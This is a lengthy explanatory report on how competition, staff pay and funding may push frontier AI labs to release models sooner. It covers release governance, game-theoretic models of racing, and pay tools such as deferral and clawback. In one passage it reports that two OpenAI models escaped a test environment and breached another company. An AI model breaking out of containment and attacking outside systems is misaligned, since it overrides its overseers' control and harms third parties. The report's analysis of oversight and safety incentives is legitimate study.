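# Incentives to Release AI Models Faster: Competition, Pay and Funding at Frontier Labs

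## How a model comes to be released, and who gains from an earlier date

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two examples. A lab releases a model when it makes the model available outside the company, either to selected customers or to everyone. Someone at the lab chooses the release date. Acceleration means releasing a model earlier, or after less testing, than the lab would have without a particular incentive.

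Competition, pay and funding could each give people at a lab a reason to release a model sooner. A lab that expects a competitor to launch in June may launch in May, to win customers before they settle on the other product. An employee who can sell their shares only at certain times may want the launch to come before the next sale. A lab about to raise money from investors may want to release a new model first, because new revenue raises the price it can ask for its shares. It is harder to establish whether people at labs act on these motives than to establish that the motives exist.

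### From training to launch

Work on a model begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. Engineers save versions of the model along the way, and testers often start on these before training ends. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that, before the launch of GPT-4o, more than 100 outside "red teamers" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) worked for several months on snapshots from different stages of training. The start date of testing therefore depends partly on what one chooses to count as the start.

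Most large labs have a written policy on dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests models, lists what these policies share, including timetables for tests during training, before release and after it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within its scope first goes through automated tests of its ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test signals possible danger. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follow if the company's Safety Advisory Group asks for them. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because they suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", which means the pace of releases had already influenced how it tests models.

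A bad test result does not rule out a release, but it obliges the lab to add safeguards. OpenAI had to do this in September 2026, when a model reached its highest threshold for cyberattack ability, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

The advisory group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, another on its safeguards. It may recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so they cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent, it said company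 leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Any employee may ask for a summary of the results or report a suspected breach of the policy, but employees cannot veto a release.

These arrangements may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which had done this work. OpenAI denies disbanding it. The company's rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels now has legal backing. The rule is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, but OpenAI still judges for itself what is acceptable.

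Anthropic gives people outside management a larger role. It designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the trust must approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Anthropic (2026) has since given the trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and has expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches.

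Governments can also object to a release. Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* reports that OpenAI put off one launch in 2026 at the US government's request and meanwhile gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. The same article describes a voluntary American scheme in which developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. From November 2026, OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

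Labs often give limited access to a model before general access, even when no government asks them to. OpenAI counts gradually widening access among its safeguards, because staff can watch for abuse while there are few users. At launch, the lab usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. A model can have separate release dates for limited and general access, weeks apart, so anyone who says it came out "early" needs to specify which date they mean.

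### What "faster" can mean

Suppose a lab starts training a model in January, has a near-final version on 1 June, finishes its planned tests on 1 July and launches on 1 August. It could launch earlier by training faster, with more chips or better methods, so that the near-final version is ready by 1 May. It could also cut the June tests from thirty days to ten. Or it could keep training and tests as planned and skip the month it had set aside in July for marketing and adding computing capacity.

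These changes all count as speed, but they affect safety quite differently. Faster training with an unchanged August launch gives the testers an extra month. Cutting the June tests shortens the testing window, which is the time safety testers have with a near-final model before its release. Removing July from the schedule doesn't harm testing if the testers had finished, but if they would have kept probing the model, it also shortens the window.

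An incentive may change one of these stages but not the others. Money for chips speeds up training but doesn't necessarily affect testing. A rival's surprise announcement on 10 June comes too late to speed up training, so the lab can only save time in June or July.

Decisions at OpenAI illustrate all three. Development slowed in August 2026, when the company paused RL training for two weeks on models that it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security requirements had caused significant delays to research. The following month the company delayed the launch of a model it had already trained because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The testing window had drawn complaints earlier, and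 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

News coverage can easily confuse a delay in release with a delay in development. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also first describes a postponed release, but then specifies that the start of pre-training for the next generation moved from November 2026 to January 2027. This more specific account is probably more reliable. If it is right, Anthropic slowed its development and had no finished model waiting to be released.

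Few public records show how much a few extra days of testing help. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay improved the results because staff had more time to draw out what the model could do. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This is some evidence that rushing makes tests worse, though it is the company's assessment of its own lapse and concerns a testing schedule rather than a launch.

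### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

A lab's preferred release date may differ from the best date for everyone. Economists usually explain such a difference by an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides.

In a hypothetical example, one more week of testing costs a lab $50 million in profit, $30 million of which goes to its rivals. Would-be users lose $10 million in benefits, beyond the price they would have paid. The extra week also lowers the expected harm from accidents and misuse by $60 million, but the lab would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. The lab launches because waiting would save it $6 million and cost it $50 million. Waiting would have been better overall, since it would have reduced expected harm by $60 million at a net cost of $30 million, which is the lab's and users'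 losses minus the rivals' gain.

If the extra week lowers expected harm by $20 million rather than $60 million, launching at once is the right decision for society as well as for the lab. The externality gives the lab a reason to hurry in both cases, but hurrying is a mistake for society only in the $60 million case.

Besides providing useful products, early release lets developers learn from uses that no tester thought of. OpenAI (2025) describes safety teams that monitor how people use its models and pass what they learn to the teams that build safeguards for later ones. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it for some dangers, such as the use of models in influence campaigns.

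Learning by release has a limit. OpenAI concedes that a wholly new kind of severe harm may require strong safeguards before anyone has experience of it. Labs can also learn some of the same lessons at lower risk by limiting access. But an unreleased model can still cause harm. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached another company. Delaying a launch does not prevent that kind of accident unless the lab also restricts its own use of the model.

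Rivals make the externality worse, because a careful lab may lose sales without making the world much safer. OpenAI has used this argument itself, calling for common safety thresholds so that competition for the market would not push developers into excessive risk, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under its own policy, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. The clause does not address release dates, but lighter safeguards presumably take less time to build.

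### When employees and employers want different things

A lab consists of people, and what is good for them may be bad for the company. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (here the employer) relies on an agent (here the employee) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. A manager who collects a bonus at launch and leaves a year later has less reason than the owners to care about a defect that appears in the third year.

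Shares are the standard remedy, and whether they work depends on the details. For example, an engineer's contract might promise her 4,800 shares, of which she receives 1,200 at the end of each year. This gradual transfer of ownership is called vesting. If she resigns after two years, she keeps 2,400 shares and loses the other 2,400.

Her company is private, so she cannot sell on a stock exchange and has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff sell shares to investors. Suppose that the shares stand at $100, that a launch would lift them to $130, and that a tender offer opens just after her second anniversary. A launch before the offer is worth $72,000 to her if she sells everything, but a launch a month after it would add nothing to what she receives for those shares. If she could not sell for another five years, a month either way would hardly matter to her, and a disaster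 after the launch would cost her a good deal. Shares can thus give their owner a reason to hurry or to wait, depending on when she can sell. The holdings that matter most are those of the people who set the launch date, which a single engineer does not.

Deferral means paying part of a reward years after the work it rewards. Here the company might hand over 1,500 of the 2,400 shares and keep the other 900 until the end of year five. If an investigation in year four finds that she signed off tests nobody had run, the company can cancel the 900. Cutting deferred pay before the employee receives it is called malus. Demanding back the 1,500 shares, or the money she got for them, is called clawback. Malus is easier to carry out because the company still holds the shares. A company can also offer safety-linked pay, which rises or falls with a measured safety result.

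These tools bring the employee's interests closer to the employer's, but they don't address harm that the employer doesn't bear. In the invented example above, the lab launches a week too soon because that benefits its owners, so employees who acted entirely in the owners' interest would launch on the same day. Deferred pay would slow that lab only if the pay depended on harm to outsiders.

### The date that nobody observes

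A lab that launches a model two days after a rival may have hurried, but it may also have chosen the date months earlier, or both labs may have bought the same generation of chips and finished at about the same time. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know when the lab would have released the same model without rivals. Researchers call this the counterfactual, and nobody observes it. Even a leaked schedule would not reveal it, because the planners already had rivals in mind when they wrote the schedule.

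OpenAI's safety reviews have reportedly become shorter. The Decoder quotes the company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, who credits automation with helping it strike "a good balance". Competition and better software would both shorten reviews, so the length of the reviews alone can't show which is responsible.

Researchers have several ways to estimate when a lab would have released a model without a given incentive. Theorists can calculate when a lab would launch with and without a rival, but the result depends on their assumptions. Experimenters can pay a randomly chosen group of volunteers for speed and compare them with the rest. This isolates the effect of the incentive, but the volunteers play for small sums and don't run a lab. Records of actual releases show dates that moved and sometimes include the reasons insiders gave. They are the most direct evidence about labs, but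 also the easiest to misread. Pay contracts and funding documents can establish only a motive, by showing how much money depended on a date and who stood to receive it.

Statistical studies of other industries come closest to showing whether incentives cause earlier launches. Researchers look for a deadline or vesting date that was set long in advance, for reasons unrelated to whether a product was ready. If launches cluster just before such dates, the incentive is the likely cause. Frontier labs have unusual owners and can alter their products after launch, so it is unclear whether they would respond as those firms did.

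## Formal models of competition over release dates

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Each firm would rather wait, but adopts early because it fears that a rival will move first. Economists call this preemption. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the idea to frontier labs. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and some of its conclusions don't follow from its equations, but its example is simple enough to work through by hand.

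### A worked example of preemption

Suppose that a model's quality after t units of development is 1 − e^(−t). Quality starts at zero and climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. Revenue is proportional to quality, and the firm discounts future money at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. For a firm with the whole market, a release at time t is therefore worth

V(t) = e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)).

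A lone firm should wait as long as quality is growing by more than 10% per unit of time. The growth rate is e^(−t) / (1 − e^(−t)), or 1 / (e^t − 1). It falls to 0.1 when e^t = 11, so the firm releases at t = ln 11, or about 2.40. Quality is then 0.91 and the release is worth 0.715.

When a rival has the same technology, the first firm to release gets a share *a* of the market, and the second gets the rest whenever it releases. If both firms planned to release at 2.40, they would split the market and earn 0.358 each. But if *a* is 0.6, a firm that released a day earlier would earn 0.6 × 0.715 = 0.429. Its rival can work this out too, so it plans to release a day before that.

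Firms stop undercutting each other when leading is worth no more than following. Once its rival has released, a firm has no one left to beat, so it waits until t = 2.40 and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. Leading earns more than this at t = 1 (0.343) but less at t = 0.5 (0.225). Leading and following earn the same when 0.6 × V(t) = 0.286, or V(t) = 0.477, which happens at about t = 0.72. For any leader's share a, the condition is V(t) = 0.715 × (1 − a) / a.

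| Leader's market share | V(t) at which leading and following are equal | First release | Quality at first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.55 | 0.585 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.477 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.307 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. Even a modest advantage, 55% of the market against 45%, more than halves the time to the first release. The firms themselves are worse off as a result. With a = 0.6, each ends up with 0.286, but could have had 0.358 if both had waited.

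Qi adds harm to outsiders, equal to the square of the missing quality, and calculates that the best release date for society is 2.64. Without any regulation, a lone firm would release at 2.40, which is close to that date. Nearly all the haste in this example therefore comes from preemption, and charging the firms for the full harm only partly corrects it. With a = 0.7, the charge delays the first release from 0.38 to 0.78.

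I would not carry that conclusion over to real labs, because the example treats a better model as a safer one.

In practice, a more capable model can be more dangerous, which is why labs' policies require stronger safeguards as capabilities grow. Market shares in the example also depend only on the order of release, so a follower with quality 0.91 gets only 40% of the market against a leader whose quality remains at 0.51. In reality, labs replace their models every few months and customers can switch.

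Qi also claims that both firms release at the same moment, which is inconsistent with these numbers. If both launched at 0.72, each would earn half of 0.477, or 0.239, and either could do better by waiting until 2.40 and earning 0.286. In the standard construction, one firm releases first and the other follows later, so preemption brings forward only the first release. Qi takes a cluster of frontier launches in November 2025 as confirmation of the theory, but the leader-and-follower version predicts a gap between launches.

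### When releasing is also a way of testing

In the preemption example, everyone knows how safe a model will be on any given date. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes instead that firms have to learn how safe a product is, either by testing it or by releasing it.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with some probability. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product, while an unsafe product causes a disaster that costs the firm L. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its product is safe and withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits can run tests, which catch some or all unsafe products and never flag a safe one. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters. The two firms' risks may be correlated, since labs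 build their AI models in similar ways.

Suppose that the chance of an unsafe product is 52%, the loss L from releasing one is 1, the two periods count equally and tests are perfect. Releasing untested has an expected profit of 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, so two firms acting together would wait for the test results. But releasing early gives a firm a lead over a rival that waits. The lead matters only if both products turn out safe, because otherwise the firms don't compete in the second period. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 0.48 × 0.48, or 23%. If the early firm keeps 70% of the market rather than 50%, its lead is worth 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046. That outweighs the expected loss of 0.04, so each firm releases an untested product whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

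If the early firm keeps only 65%, the lead is worth 0.035 and neither firm would go first alone. But once one firm releases, the other can join at half the expected loss, 0.02, because the two share the market and its liabilities. Both firms may wait or both may rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in this case to fear of missing out. If the products' safety is perfectly correlated, so that either both are safe or both are unsafe, the chance that both are safe rises to 48% and the lead is worth 0.072, so both firms are certain to rush.

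Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose that both products share the same flaws, the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and a firm that releases early keeps 60% of the market. By the paper's formulas, the firms would earn a combined 0.20 if both released early and 0.14 if both waited, because they learn more from real use than from the tests. Yet neither releases early, because each earns more by waiting whatever its rival does, and each would rather learn from the other's release. If the rival waits, a firm earns 0.04 by releasing early and 0.07 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the firm earns 0.10 by doing the same and 0.16 by waiting.

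In this model, the firms' reluctance to go first leads to too little early release from their own point of view, but not necessarily from society's. If a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders, and the second period does not matter far more than the first, Choi and colleagues find that society is better off when neither firm releases early.

They also ask how much of the harm a firm should have to pay for. Let D be the total harm from a disaster and C the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. A lone firm chooses the best date for society when

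L = D / (1 + C).

For instance, if a disaster does 30 units of harm and consumers gain 2 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm should be liable for 10. Making it pay all 30 would leave it too cautious, because it would bear the whole harm while collecting only a third of the benefit. This rule also aligns two firms' interests with society's if they act together, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other. To reduce racing, Choi and colleagues suggest shrinking the first-mover advantage, encouraging more varied technical approaches, or regulating releases directly. Their results also assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which a lab can't count on once it has let people download a model.

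### Racing for a prize of negative value

Much of the theory about AI races builds on the game in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the winner's level determines the probability of a disaster. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning. Competitors don't choose a release date, but later authors have kept the game's trade-off between safety and being first.

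*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety, so whatever it spends on one it can't spend on the other. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms still race.

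A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while losing to a rival has an expected value of −20, because the firm faces the same risk without the prize. Each firm therefore prefers to compete. They would all be better off, at zero, if nobody built the technology, but no firm can bring that about alone. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda gives the same explanation, and her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that it could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation that would bind them.

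Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can afford more safety work as well as more speed. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. Predicting whether a large funding round will make a lab more reckless or give it time to be careful therefore requires knowing how many rivals it has.

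### Whether more competitors make the race worse

Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues, including Polborn, find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes them less reckless.

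In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and so more likely to win the prize. However, the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. All players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the player who most values winning determines how tight they can be.

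Polborn's formula gives a probability of catastrophe of 9.1% with two players, 6.8% with five and 4.1% with ten under three illustrative assumptions: the benefit of winning is half the harm from a catastrophe, a player's chance of winning is proportional to how loose its restrictions are, and risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. With more players, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to make a player win, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. The figures also assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because one player's caution makes no difference if the others take no precautions.

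The two models' results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the source of danger. In Polborn's model, a player who loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk by the same amount however many rivals it has. In a race to be first, a firm's caution matters mostly if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. Polborn's players can also be careful without spending anything, while firms in the 2026 model have to pay for safety out of a budget that shrinks as more firms share the pool.

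A third model supports this explanation. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab moves faster as the number of labs grows, as long as adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each extra lab adds danger of its own, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The better assumption depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose whichever model refuses least, so the loosest safeguards matter most, as Polborn assumes. Accidents during development can happen at any lab, so each additional lab adds to the risk.

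In the preemption model, the effect of adding competitors depends on whether they take customers from the leader. Qi keeps the leader's share fixed and divides the rest among the followers. With a leader's share of 60%, going from two firms to three cuts each follower's share from 40% to 20% and moves the first release from 0.72 to 0.28. But a third competitor would probably take customers from the leader too. If the leader always sold one and a half times as much as each follower, the shares would be 43%, 29% and 29%, and the first release would stay at 0.72. The release date depends only on the ratio between the leader's share and a follower's share, so Qi's case against competition relies on the assumption that the leader loses nothing to newcomers.

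### How much faster rivals might go

Gan quantifies how racing affects the pace of development, rather than the release date. In this formal model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. They start with an AI model that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race take 18 months to do this. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%.

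The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The remaining unknown is how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and Gan adjusts this number until the labs in the model choose to spend exactly half. The model therefore illustrates how much harm racing would do if those assumptions held, but it can't show how fast real labs race.

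The same caution applies to its account of why labs race. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period, and a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 1.39. At the assumed speed, one more month of delay would lower that total by 0.083 and the probability by about two percentage points. Impatience for profit, combined with each lab counting only its own share of the danger, would justify adding just 0.0075 to the total to save a month. Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest's share is smaller if one first makes labs count the whole danger, because the two motives reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65% when the risk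 at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

But this method attributes to competition any haste that the model doesn't explain. The model leaves out staff waiting to sell shares and investors waiting for a launch, so if these pressures made real labs hurry, the method would still attribute their haste to competition. It would do the same if the people running labs thought catastrophe much less likely than 75%.

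Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves far less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would lead others to slow down. Both find that rivals would slow down in response, but they disagree about how much.

The models also differ on what happens when labs share their technology. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Choi and colleagues likewise favour public support for models that anyone can download, as a way to weaken the first-mover advantage. Qi argues that when a slower firm gives its model away, the leader may rush to earn what it can before the free version arrives. These claims are compatible, because labs have less to race for once technology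 is shared but may hurry if they expect a rival to share it soon.

### Rivals who can watch each other

In the preemption example, a firm decides once, and its rival cannot punish it for going early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep responding to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full-speed development. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

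The firms may race, or they may keep pace with safety research. If one firm stops pacing and pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, so the lead is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the danger is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

When the risk is constant, the lower limit equals the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 5% a year, and that safety research moves at 60% of full speed, so that pacing would raise them by 3%. Pacing then costs the firms 2% a year, and they will pace only if racing carries at least a 2% annual risk of disaster. This calculation includes only the firms' own lost profits, so racing could still be worthwhile for them even if the technology were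 very dangerous to everyone else. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

Greater danger leads the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to restrain themselves, whereas the firms in the AGI race model can keep racing even when winning has a negative value. A likely reason is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously and can stop at any point, with no final prize for a rival to win if they pause. There is therefore less reason to expect labs to restrain each other if one of them is likely to gain a decisive and permanent lead.

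Secrecy makes restraint even harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. The longer this lag, the bigger the lead a firm can gain before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to cheat. An agreement that only delays releases could therefore backfire, because labs would learn later what their rivals had built. It would work better if labs could also inspect each other's unreleased models.

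### Does a mandatory waiting period backfire?

Qi concludes that a compulsory waiting period would make released models worse. Under the proposed rule, a firm that announces its model is ready must wait a fixed time before releasing it and can't improve it during the wait. According to Qi, firms would respond by announcing earlier. In the example where the leader's share is 70%, a wait of 0.19 would move the announcement from 0.38 to 0.19. The firm would still release the model at 0.38, but its quality would be 0.17 instead of 0.32.

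Qi acknowledges that the result depends on freezing the model, but even with that assumption, the result doesn't follow from the equations. The wait delays both firms' revenue by the same amount, so it reduces the value of leading and of following in the same proportion, and the date at which the two values are equal doesn't change. Announcing first at 0.19 would be worth 0.117, while following would be worth 0.211, so no firm would announce first at that date. The leader would announce at 0.38, as before, and release a model of the same quality at 0.57.

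If firms could keep improving their models during the wait, they would announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38 with the usual quality, so the rule would change nothing. Qi's result combines the early announcement from this case with the frozen quality from the case where firms cannot do so.

A waiting period could still backfire if a firm is aiming for a particular release date. Suppose a lab must launch by 1 August because staff can sell shares the following week. A 30-day wait, during which the model can't be changed, would force the lab to stop development by 2 July. Whether the public would be worse off depends on what happens in July. Qi's model can't show this because quality in it depends only on development time. Testers would have a month with the exact version the lab meant to release, and if they found a serious flaw, the lab would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its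 date.

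## Formal models of pay, deferral and clawback

The models of competition treat each lab as a single decision-maker, but its staff respond to their own contracts. A contract can reward a launch, which everyone can see, more easily than it can reward finding dangers, because nobody knows how many a tester missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) found in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that an employer who rewards only the visible task can do worse than one who pays a flat salary.

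### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

In their model, an employee divides her attention between several tasks. For a salary alone, she does a certain amount of work and divides it as her employer asks. A bonus for one task makes her work harder, but she also shifts attention to that task from the others.

A hypothetical employee works 40 hours a week, partly on shipping a model and partly on looking for dangers in it. Suppose the value of her work is the hours of shipping multiplied by the hours of testing, because neither is useful without the other. On a salary, she splits her time evenly, as her employer asks, and produces 20 × 20 = 400. If the lab adds a bonus for each hour of shipping, she spends all her time shipping. Even if she works 60 hours to earn a larger bonus, she produces 60 × 0 = 0.

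Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in a case like this has no bonus, however accurately the employer can measure the first task. In their example, homeowners seldom offer a builder extra for finishing a renovation on time, although delays can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because a builder in a hurry would neglect details that the homeowner can't check. Commercial clients can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality. By the same reasoning, a launch bonus does less damage at a lab that can check how well its staff have tested a model.

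Usually a bonus draws away only some of the effort from the other task. If the lab can measure shipping exactly, the best reward for an extra hour of it is

reward = S − d × T,

where S is what that hour is worth to the lab, T is what an hour of testing is worth to it, and d is the testing time that each extra hour of shipping displaces. With S = $300, T = $400 and d = 0.5, the reward should be $100. If an hour of testing were worth more than $600, the lab should offer nothing for shipping.

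The lab will use its own values in this formula. If it bears only a tenth of the harm that testing prevents, an hour of testing worth $400 to society is worth $40 to the lab, and the best reward for it to offer for shipping rises to $280. The multitask argument therefore gives a lab a selfish reason to avoid large launch bonuses, but a weaker one than society has.

An employer can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should put the work that is easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, with strong rewards only in the first. A lab might reward engineers for shipping and pay testers a fixed salary. That keeps bonuses from drawing testers away from testing, but it does little for safety if the engineers can launch without the testers. Rules can also partly replace rewards. A lab that forbids any launch before the tests are finished doesn't have to pay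 anyone to resist launching early.

### Whether shares make staff careful

An accident would cut the value of a lab's shares, so staff who own shares have some reason to be careful. Whether that is enough depends on how their expected loss from an accident compares with their expected gain from a faster release.

Suppose a manager holds $10 million in shares. Launching a month early would raise the share price by 2%, which is worth $200,000 to her, but would also raise the chance of a serious accident by 3 percentage points. If an accident would make the shares worthless, launching early costs her 0.03 × $10 million = $300,000 on average, so she waits. If an accident would only halve the price, the expected cost is $150,000, so she launches.

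Giving the manager more shares would not change either decision, because the gain and the loss grow together. More shares would help if she had another reason to hurry, such as a launch bonus, because a larger shareholding could outweigh it. Shares make a manager act more like an owner, but owners may also want an early launch.

Limited liability is one reason they might. Shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay for harm beyond it. If the company is worth $50 billion, an accident that does $500 billion of damage can cost the manager no more than one that does $50 billion. The share price may not even fall to zero, since it reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or departing customers make the company pay for it.

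*Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail* (Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2016) studies this problem in banks that the government is likely to rescue. In an invented example, a bank owes lenders $90 million, and the government will certainly repay them if the bank can't. A safe project returns $110 million. A risky one returns $130 million with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, an average of $104 million. The safe project is better for society, but it leaves the owners only $20 million. The risky one leaves them 0.8 × $40 million = $32 million on average and costs taxpayers an average of $18 million. An executive whose bonus is proportional to the value of the owners' stake will choose the risky project. The paper shows that ordinary share-linked pay can be enough to produce this result, even if the contract is designed correctly.

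Labs don't have insured depositors, but their owners are in a similar position to bank owners when accident victims can't recover their losses. One solution would be to subtract the cost to outsiders from the share returns that determine pay. *Fixing bankers' pay* (2015), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, estimates that for banks this adjustment could be around 10% of the value of their equity. It also warns that nobody has a reliable measure of the government guarantee for an individual bank. The expected harm from releasing an AI model would presumably be even harder to measure.

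Selling shares early further weakens the manager's incentive to wait. Suppose that an accident would make the shares worthless, but she can sell half of them just after launch, before anything has gone wrong. Her expected loss falls from $300,000 to $150,000, while she still gains $200,000, so she now prefers to launch early. This assumes the buyers don't know that the lab took extra risk by cutting its tests short. If they knew, they would pay less, and selling early wouldn't help her.

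### What deferral adds and what it costs

Deferring pay gives the employer time to learn whether a manager was careful. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank manager who decides once, at the start, how much effort to put into controlling risk. More effort lowers the chance of failure at every later date. The owners can't see the effort, only whether the bank has failed. The longer it survives, the stronger the evidence that the manager was careful. The owners therefore offer a bonus that she receives only if the bank has not failed by a certain date.

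Delaying the bonus makes it more expensive, because the manager discounts future money more heavily than the owners do. The owners should keep delaying it as long as the evidence grows at a higher percentage rate than the cost of her impatience. If a bank of given quality is equally likely to fail each year, evidence grows in proportion to time, so it doubles between the first year and the second but grows by only a tenth between the tenth and the eleventh. Without pressure from outside job offers, the best delay is then 1 divided by the difference between the two annual discount rates. If that difference is 25 percentage points, the owners should pay her after four years.

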